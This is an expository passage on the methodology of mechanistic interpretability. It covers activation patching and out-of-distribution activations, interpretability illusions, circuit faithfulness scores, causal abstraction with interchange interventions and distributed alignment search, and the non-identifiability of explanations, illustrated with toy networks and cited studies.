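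Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that it is nearly unavoidable for patching to move activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from the origin. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes prevents this. In a box, each neuron can take any of its values regardless of the others' values, which is full overlap. Patching single neurons is therefore guaranteed to stay within the natural range only where recordings would already have contained the combinations that patching creates.

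They also measured the problem in Llama models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching learned directions. In each case the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

Leaving the normal range is sometimes harmless. If later layers use only the sign of some direction, changing its value from 2 to an unprecedented 5 makes no difference to them. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues built a small classifier with four activations h₁ to h₄ and a hidden unit that computes

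max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit is 0 on every natural input of either class. To turn class B into class A, the intervention added the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One of the two class B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0), became (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value rose to 0.5. The classifier then output "A", as intended, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in classifying natural inputs. In an extended version with an added context signal, the same change seemed fine at low signal strengths but produced a third class at strengths between 0.75 and 1, where unmodified runs never produce that class.

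Their remedy applies to methods that learn which direction to patch. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs where the relevant variables already have the intended values, and average them to get a target t. Training then adds a penalty for altered activations h that stray from the target:

½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. In a synthetic task, a version applied only to the causally relevant directions cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training.

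The last result is the best reason to care about distance, because it links leaving the normal range to worse predictions elsewhere. But Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target is also an average, so it can be an activation that never occurs, like the centre of the circle. And if the rest of a layer determines A, no such remedy can change A and stay within the normal range without changing other components too.

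### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching a direction can mislead, because a direction can combine a component that carries information with one that affects the output, even if no single component does both. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the result an interpretability illusion.

Take a network in which A copies the input X and determines the output. Two further components span a plane. D also copies X, but nothing later depends on it. Z is 0 on every input, but the output would respond if it changed:

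A = X, D = X, Z = 0, Y = A + 2Z

Now patch the diagonal direction of the plane, (1, 1)/√2, from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0. The source point is (D, Z) = (1, 0), and its value along the diagonal is 1/√2. The target point is (0, 0), with a value of 0. Giving the target the source's value moves it to

(1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (½, ½)

Z is now ½, so Y = 0 + 2 × ½ = 1, the output of the source run. The outputs match like this for every pair of inputs. By this test the diagonal carries X to the output, but in unmodified runs all of the effect goes through A. The diagonal gets its information about X from D and its effect on Y from Z. Patching D alone does nothing, and neither does patching Z alone, since Z is 0 in both runs.

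Makelov and colleagues describe this as activating a dormant parallel pathway using a causally disconnected part of the activations. They ask for further evidence that a direction is faithful to the normal computation, but don't reject patching directions. In the example, one could split the diagonal into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and the effect vanishes when one patches only the first part.

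In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also argue that the illusions reported in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

I think both sides have a point. The patch in the example doesn't show how the network normally computes Y. But "dormant" is always relative to a set of inputs. If Z becomes active on other prompts, or when A fails, it is a real backup pathway like those found by ablation, and the patch reveals something true about the network. Testing the direction on a wider range of inputs would help show whether Z is such a pathway.

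### Scores that depend on the method

Circuit faithfulness shows how much these choices matter in practice. For the IOI task, the usual score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model prefer the right name over the wrong one:

100 × (average preference of the circuit) / (average preference of the full model)

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small by hand and reported a score of 87% when they replaced everything outside it with mean activations. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures, and the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at all positions in the text than at only the positions the circuit specifies. The score even depended on the number of prompts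 used to calculate the mean.

The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. The IOI circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few individual prompts. An average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

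These disagreements can arise because different kinds of ablation define different correct circuits. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit has to include the connection, whereas resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the correct circuit can leave the connection out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three found exactly the correct circuit once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define that circuit and to search for it.

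Li and Janson's results from the same year show that the choice of ablation method can also change how good a circuit appears. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the hand-built circuit had 29% less error than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error. So the hand-built circuit looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation, but poor under the other methods. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, studies from 2025 still find that circuits vary with minor experimental choices and often fail to generalise to new inputs. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, prompts and formula used to calculate it.

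### What a rerun leaves open

As the first section argued, rerunning a stored prompt answers a counterfactual about a named activation, although Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable. They write the claim that a set of components S was necessary on input x₀ as

Y(x₀) under do(S = 0) ≠ Y(x₀)

and say that it needs a structural model of what stays fixed. The network is that model.

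They are right that someone must specify what stays fixed, but this is part of stating the question. If B takes over when A fails, "would the model have refused without A?" has one answer if B can respond and another if B keeps its recorded value. The answer also depends on the value that replaces A's. Suppose A was 1 on a logged run of the network with Y = (A − 2)². Setting A to 0 would have made the output 4, setting it to 2 would have made the output 0, and setting it to 3 would have left the output at 1. "If A had been different" might also mean that the prompt had been different in a way that changed A, and then A's neighbours would have changed too. Once someone has chosen a version of the question, they can answer it by rerunning the model.

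Even if we know every counterfactual, we may not know what caused an output. In the OR network with X = 1, removing either A or B alone would have left the output at 1, and removing both would have changed it to 0. Whether A was a cause on that occasion depends on how we define a cause, so more runs wouldn't settle it. Mueller thinks interpretability researchers should keep using the counterfactual approach anyway, because its main alternatives either come close to equating causation with correlation or are hard to apply to transformers.

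A rerun also covers only one prompt. Testing more prompts supports a claim about prompts of that kind, but extending the claim to all future jailbreaks requires assuming that they will resemble the prompts tested.

Intervening on a component also doesn't settle counterfactuals about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful. We could add the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts to the model's activations, or patch in activations from a similar request that it refused. The model might refuse in one case and comply in the other. Each result would show how the model behaves with the activations we inserted, but neither would show which insertion, if any, is equivalent to recognising the request as harmful.

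## How does causal abstraction match components to steps of an algorithm?

One way to add three numbers is to add the first two and then the third:

S = X1 + X2, Y = S + X3

An alternative algorithm stores only the first number, T = X1, and then adds the other two to get Y = T + X2 + X3. Any network that adds correctly gives the same outputs as both algorithms. Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm also correctly simplifies a network's inner steps. This standard is stricter than the one behind LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, however different they are inside.

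Two small networks each have components P and Q and output Y = P + Q. In the early-sum network, P = X1 + X2 and Q = X3. In the late-sum network, P = X1 and Q = X2 + X3. Under causal abstraction, P should count as carrying the sum S = X1 + X2 in the early-sum network but not in the late-sum one.

### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction uses two maps to compare a network with an algorithm. The alignment map τ (also called the abstraction map) turns a full set of the network's activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

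Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the main condition as two routes that must end in the same place. One route is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting activations. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. For every input x and every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Network(x, i)) = Algorithm(τ(x), ω(i))

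When this holds, the two routes commute. For example, on input (1, 2, 3), do(P = 9) gives the early-sum network P = 9, Q = 3 and Y = 12, which translates to S = 9 and Y = 12. Translating the intervention first gives do(S = 9), and the algorithm then computes Y = 9 + 3 = 12. With no intervention, the condition is only that the ordinary runs match.

The condition would be too easy to meet if researchers could choose ω freely. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which Y copies X with one in which X and Y are unconnected. Setting X to 1 in the first has the same result as setting both variables to 1 in the second. If only such pairs of interventions counted, each model would be an abstraction of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. An intervention on the network counts as do(S = 9) only if it fixes S at 9 under τ and leaves the algorithm's other variables free.

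Constructive abstraction also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and a spare group holds the neurons that the algorithm leaves out. A separate function computes each variable's value from its group alone. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three blocs of 33, which a simpler model represents by three vote totals. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc translates into setting its total, but setting only one vote has no translation because the total still depends on the other 32.

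### Swapping one step

Researchers test the condition with interchange interventions, which patch an activation in the network and make the corresponding change in the algorithm. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), S is 9 in the source run, and putting that value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the rival algorithm, T is 4 in the source run, and putting that value into the base run gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

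Without a swap, both networks output 6 on the base and 15 on the source. Swapping P between the same two runs makes the early-sum network output 12 and the late-sum network output 9, so a single swap is enough to distinguish them.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = average over bases b and sources s of 1[network output after the swap = algorithm output after the swap]

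where 1[...] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if not. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every inner variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect at both levels, although more than one explanation may achieve this.

The score depends on the choice of input pairs. The two addition algorithms predict the same output whenever the base and source have the same X2. If every input is a random digit from 0 to 9, this happens for 10% of pairs, so the late-sum network would score 10% on the hypothesis that P carries S. If X2 never varied, the network would score 100%. On tasks with yes-or-no answers, a wrong algorithm can score around 50% by luck.

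### Why agreement in recordings is weaker

Geiger and colleagues note that when the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. With 1,000 inputs there are a million ordered pairs, and unmodified runs cover only the 1,000 that pair an input with itself.

Recordings can still rule out a match. In the late-sum network, P is 4 on both (4, 5, 6) and (4, 0, 6), but S is 9 on the first and 4 on the second, so S can't be a function of P. Recordings alone can't confirm a match, though. Suppose we add a component R = X1 + X2 to the late-sum network and connect it to nothing. R equals S on every run, but swapping its value leaves the output at 6 instead of changing it to 12.

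As in the earlier residual-stream example, a recorded run can sometimes replace an intervention if we know how the components are connected. Running the early-sum network on the input (4, 5, 3) gives P = 9 and Q = 3, the same values the swap produces.

### Searching for a rotation

Many networks don't keep each variable in its own neurons. Let a third network compute

P = 0.8S − 0.6X3, Q = 0.6S + 0.8X3, Y = 0.2P + 1.4Q

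The network still outputs S + X3, but neurons P and Q each mix S and X3. Replacing P's value on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6) gives an output of 6.6, and doing the same with Q gives 14.4. Replacing S alone would give 9 + 3 = 12, so neither neuron matches S, even though the network represents it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for S in a rotated set of axes. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and a number k of coordinates to swap, and then repeats these steps:

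1. Run the network on a base and a source, and store the layer's activations from both.
2. Rotate both sets of activations with a matrix R, so that each new coordinate is a weighted mixture of neurons.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network finish the run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer.

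Training changes only R, not the network or the algorithm. In the example, the activations (P, Q) are (0.6, 4.2) on the base and (3.6, 10.2) on the source. A suitable rotation maps (P, Q) to (0.8P + 0.6Q, −0.6P + 0.8Q), which gives (3, 3) for the base and (9, 6) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3). Rotating back gives (5.4, 7.8), and the network outputs 0.2 × 5.4 + 1.4 × 7.8 = 12.

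Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such cases. They translate the network into new variables with a reversible map, such as a rotation, and then group those variables instead of neurons. The right k is usually unknown, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for it with a learned mask. The mask is trained along with the rotation and controls how much of each coordinate to swap.

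### An application to equality

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced DAS and tested it on a puzzle from psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both match or neither does. The answer is therefore "true" for both (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). The natural algorithm checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and then compares the results. The researchers trained a three-layer network that solved the puzzle perfectly, including for objects that were not in its training data.

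The researchers compared the natural algorithm with two alternatives that give the same answers. One computes only w = x as an intermediate step, and the other stores only the identity of w. The table shows the best IIA for each layer, and the best found in the first layer without a learned rotation. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Inner variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, no learned rotation |
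|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = x and y = z | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| w = x only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first layer therefore seems to encode both equalities, spread across its neurons. The high score for w = x alone is consistent with this, because that algorithm is the natural algorithm with a step left out. The scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

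The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks to test whether it could create a match out of random structure. It couldn't in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take this as reassurance that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour. The rise in IIA also suggests that a high score is weaker evidence of a real match when the layer is very wide. The trained networks in the table had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so random structure is unlikely to explain their scores.

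A second experiment showed that a perfect score can be misleading. It used a BERT model that decides whether one sentence entails another, where the sentences differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm checks whether the first word entails the second, then reverses the answer if there is a negation. In layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.56 for a search through groups of neurons. But the part of the layer that supposedly carried the entailment relation could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word (an IIA of up to 0.98). It stored both words, and the network may not have compared them yet.

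The same thing can happen with addition. If three neurons copy X1, X2 and X3, swapping the first two together gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as if they carried S. By the definition of constructive abstraction they do carry it, because the function that computes S from them can add their values. To find out whether the network has already computed a variable, researchers also need to try splitting it. In the equality puzzle, this test scored 0.51 at best, so that network had moved from representing the objects to representing the relation between them.

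### Older methods as very short algorithms

Geiger and colleagues show that many earlier methods also test whether an algorithm abstracts a network, but the algorithms are so short that testing them reveals little about inner steps.

| Method | Algorithm | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Input → output | Outputs on inputs close to the one being explained |
| Mediation analysis | Input → component → output | The component's indirect effect and the total effect |
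| Ablating a concept | Input → output ← switch | With the switch on, the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Testing a circuit | Input → output ← switch | With the switch on, the task still works |

In the last two rows, the switch variable is 1 when someone ablates the component, or everything outside the circuit, and 0 otherwise. Activation patching is the part of an interchange intervention performed on the network. Path patching repeats this step, inserting activations from runs that have already been patched.

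Both addition networks pass the simpler tests. In each, the input affects the output only through P and Q. Zeroing P on (1, 2, 3) changes the answer from 6 to 3 in the early-sum network and from 6 to 5 in the late-sum network. These tests show that P matters, but not whether it carries S. Geiger and colleagues likewise observe that ablation studies are meant to test whether a model uses a concept, not to describe how the model uses it.

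Causal scrubbing comes closer to testing the algorithm. It replaces the activations that supposedly carry a variable with ones from inputs where that variable has the same value, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. For the base (1, 2, 3), P's activation could come from (0, 3, 7), where S is also 3, and Q's from (8, 1, 3), where X3 is also 3. The early-sum network still outputs 6, but the late-sum network outputs 0 + 4 = 4, which counts against the hypothesis that its P carries S. However, causal scrubbing never gives S a new value in the algorithm, so it doesn't directly check the algorithm's predictions for such a change.

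### Partial matches

Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers also need to measure how close the match is. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) used the largest distance between the two routes over all interventions. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance, how much weight each intervention gets, and how to summarise the results. IIA is the version that scores each swap as right or wrong and averages the scores.

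One example compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two differ by 10 whenever there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. The average distance is therefore 4.5, the largest is 10, and 55% of pairs match exactly. The largest distance is more useful than the other two measures if a single rare failure would be serious.

A useful abstraction must be simpler than the network as well as score well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an abstraction η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by less than η, and notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

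An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for large groups in which nearly all pairs are linked. They trained GPT-2 small to compute (a AND b) OR c, where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, and DAS found a place in layer 7 that matched this variable with an IIA of 0.78.

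The inputs fell into two groups, one where a AND b was false and one where it was true, as we would expect if that place carried only c. Swapping c instead of the final answer gives the wrong output only when c is false in the source run and a AND b differs between the two runs. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ ≈ 19% of pairs, so the IIA would be about 0.81, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis and found a AND b as a separate step, and then a. The results favour this order of steps over (a OR c) AND (b OR c), which has the same outputs.

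In another test, Gemma 2 read ten short statements about who filled which container and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for those in the middle. Because the method picks groups whose members agree, agreement within them is partly guaranteed. Li and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to assign new prompts to groups, and IIA was still 90% when the classifier used only the statement's position.

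High agreement within a group can also be almost uninformative. Li and colleagues examined directions in a Llama model that were supposed to represent a city's language. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping "English" for "English" should change nothing, so directions with no effect would also score well within these groups.

All these methods start from a proposed algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing causal discovery method can find an abstraction without a proposed algorithm if the graph of the detailed system has a low-rank structure. This assumption suits systems in which many neurons have similar roles. The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations where the right abstraction is known, with some from a qualitative analysis of a network that does arithmetic.

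### Matches that come from the search

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that matching under interchange is necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of a network's steps. Their main example is the carry in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

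Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but searches using only rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom by adding a linear map on two of the coordinates after the rotation, and the swaps then worked much better. But when they deleted those two dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The model could do almost all of its addition without the supposed carry variable, which is strong evidence against the variable but not proof, since other components may have compensated for the deletion.

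They attribute this to the search joining two unrelated directions. The first separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the second raises or lowers the answer by 10. The learned map converts a difference along the first into a change along the second, so the swap has the expected effect even if the model itself never connects them. The illusion Makelov and colleagues describe is similar, but it requires one direction that later layers ignore and another that is normally inactive. Here, both directions can have other uses in the model.

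Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the inputs are clustered tightly enough relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. With arbitrary non-linear maps, any network can match any algorithm.

They also found a way to check for the problem, by moving prompts around the two learned dimensions and recording how the output changed. For a real feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, unmodified prompts already lay in the region that produces the right kind of verb. For the carry, the inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. A researcher who reports a high IIA can make the same comparison to test whether the swapped direction also predicts the output in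 unmodified runs.

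## Do interventions single out one explanation?

Comparing runs with swapped directions to unmodified runs can expose some false matches, but two different explanations might still pass every test researchers use. In a small enough network, they can find out how often this happens by testing every candidate explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logical functions.

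### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues first consider a network that computes the XOR of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation of this network consists of an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the location of each gate in the network. They call two explanations incompatible if both explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but contain different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

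Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then search the network for it. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the results of both approaches. For the first, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit they kept, they then listed every set of gates that agreed with its activations. For the second, they took two algorithms for XOR, tried every way of assigning their inner gates to groups of neurons, and kept the mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

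| What they counted | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Computes XOR without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings of those circuits | Every gate agrees with its neuron's activations | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in total |
| Mappings for the two algorithms | Every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts | 159 |

All 159 mappings are minimal, which here means that no larger perfect mapping contains any of them. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was not enough to identify the algorithm or its location.

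As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components.

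When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same components for a huge number of tasks, also have fewer explanations. Training with noisy inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400.

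They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had too many possible circuits to enumerate, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that performed the task perfectly. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so a larger network and more realistic data do not by themselves make the circuit unique.

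### Which readings could more interventions separate?

The count of 45,543 readings may exaggerate the problem, because the gates only had to agree with activations from ordinary runs of each circuit. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Some differ only in the gate assigned to the output neuron, which takes as inputs the binary values C and D assigned to the two neurons before it. In one reading the output is NOT C, and in another it is D AND NOT C. These gates disagree only when C and D are both 0, which never happens in the circuit's ordinary runs. Forcing both neurons to low values could therefore show which gate fits the circuit.

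Other readings differ because of how they divide a neuron's activation into 0 and 1. The thresholds in the list imply that one first-layer neuron has three levels:

| Inputs | Activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) with the lower threshold and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) with the higher one. If three-valued variables were allowed, the simplest description would be that the neuron encodes how many inputs are 1. Both readings are therefore coarse versions of one correct description, so calling them incompatible seems too strong.

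The mappings are better evidence that interventions can fail to single out one explanation, because every one of them passed the interchange tests. But even these include some duplicates. In the second network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, 12 mappings in all. Two of the formulas are

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

where A and B are now the inputs. These formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether 1 means true or false for the inner gates. The other two formulas form a similar pair. Merging the duplicates leaves six mappings, which still disagree about where the network computes OR and whether it uses an extra step.

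### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general definition of an interpretability task that helps to locate the source of such disagreements. A task has three parts: a distribution μ over the queries an explanation should answer, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. A query might be "what would the network output if A were 1?". Let q(network) be the true answer to a query q and Sₑ(q) the answer that explanation e gives. The explanation's overall error is

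L(e) = average over queries q from μ of D(q(network), Sₑ(q))

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the smallest error, apart from differences we agree to ignore. If the queries are interchange interventions and each answer is scored as right or wrong, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − L(e), where L(e) is the error of explanation e.

The paper's example is the OR network, in which A and B both copy a bit X and Y = A OR B. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits. Each circuit predicts the network's behaviour by setting every component outside it to 0. The table gives each circuit's error for two sets of queries when X is equally often 0 and 1. The wider set gives equal weight to the unmodified network and to setting A or B to 0 or 1.

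| Circuit | Unmodified runs only | With the four interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

As before, only the complete circuit also predicts every intervention. The circuit with only A makes mistakes on two of the five queries. Because it leaves out B, it wrongly predicts 0 under do(A = 0) when X is 1, and it misses the effect of do(B = 1) when X is 0. Each mistake occurs for half the inputs, so the average error is (½ + ½)/5 = 0.2.

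Removing queries can never shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, because an explanation that is correct on every query is also correct on any subset of them. Some wrong explanations may also be correct on that subset. Allowing more candidate explanations can't shrink the set either. Researchers can therefore reduce ambiguity by using more queries or allowing fewer explanations. This applies only to exact fits. If every explanation makes some errors, changing the queries can also change which one scores best.

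### Two inputs that are always equal

When important queries are missing, an alignment can attribute an output to the wrong input. In the toy network, let A copy X1, let B copy X2 and let Y = A, and suppose that X1 and X2 are always equal. The proposed algorithm has one input Z, an inner variable M = Z and an output equal to M. Aligning Z with X2, M with A and the algorithm's output with Y attributes Y to X2, although Y depends only on X1.

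| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention on A and M | Network: X2, A, Y | Algorithm: Z, M, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), excluded | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Interventions on A can't expose the mistake because they override whatever normally sets A. Only inputs such as (1, 0) would expose it, and the puzzle excludes them.

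One reply is that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. For any finite list of tested inputs, someone could build a network that behaves as expected on the list and differently elsewhere. For instance, the network could add 1 to its output for every input that isn't on the list. Finite testing therefore always relies on some assumption that rules such networks out.

Another reply is that an explanation is allowed to cover only a narrow range of inputs, as long as it states the condition X1 = X2. Under that condition, the algorithm's predictions are correct, but the explanation is still wrong about how the network produces its output. A good account of the mechanism should also help predict what happens on the input (1, 0).

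The puzzle is much easier for someone who has the weights, since the network has an arrow from X1 to A and none from X2. But in a large network, both inputs might have arrows to A, and a researcher would have to find out which arrow matters on the prompts being studied. The most direct way would be to use prompts in which the two inputs differ.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

Additional queries may not help if the set of admissible explanations is too large. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this for causal abstraction with unrestricted alignment maps. The theorem says that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, as tested by interchange interventions, if five assumptions hold:

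1. There are at most countably many inputs, as with texts or digital images.
2. Each layer's activations determine the input.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output, with no ties.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that computes the same outputs as the network. The second assumption is plausible for transformers because their activations almost always determine the prompt.

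The late-sum network illustrates the proof. It computes P = X1, Q = X2 + X3 and Y = P + Q, so it never computes X1 + X2. Suppose the inputs are digits, and add a third component R = X2 that does not affect the output. P, Q and R together now determine the input. We can construct a map that makes the network match the algorithm that computes S = X1 + X2 and then Y = S + X3, as follows.

We can give every input a serial number and translate its activations into three new coordinates, each equal to that number. If the base (1, 2, 3) has number 17 and the source (4, 5, 6) has number 42, their activations become (17, 17, 17) and (42, 42, 42). The first coordinate can then stand for S, because a table can map each serial number to its value of S, which gives a perfect match on unmodified runs.

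Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17, 17), a combination that no input produces. We have not yet chosen which activations this combination maps back to. Under the algorithm, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose unused activations that give 12, such as P = 5.5, Q = 6.5 and R = 0. We do the same for every other pair of inputs, choosing different activations each time so that the map stays reversible. Every swap now gives the right output because we designed the map to produce it.

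The general proof does this one layer at a time. There are countably many activations to label and uncountably many real numbers, so there are always enough distinct labels and unused activations. The spare neuron keeps the label that the swap would otherwise remove, so the later layers still receive the necessary information. The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from a limited number of examples.

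### What happens when the map is learned

To test whether such maps can be learned, the researchers compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks of adjustable complexity. On the puzzle about pairs of equal objects, rotations again gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first. The non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network computes equality. The most complex map also exceeded 80% on randomly initialised networks. But IIA stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores only the first object, which the researchers attribute to the map's limited capacity.

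They then tested Pythia language models on the IOI task of naming the person who receives something. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, though these models can't do the task. (The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so this result goes beyond what it proves.) The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, and its results depended heavily on the complexity of the map:

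| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| One or two non-linear layers | Perfect later in training |
| Four non-linear layers | High for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Eight non-linear layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |

An IIA of 100% is weak evidence without a limit on the map, or at least a comparison with a random network. Simpler maps succeed as the model learns, which suggests that training makes the variable easier to find. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map may learn part of the task.

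### Restricting the maps and testing on new inputs

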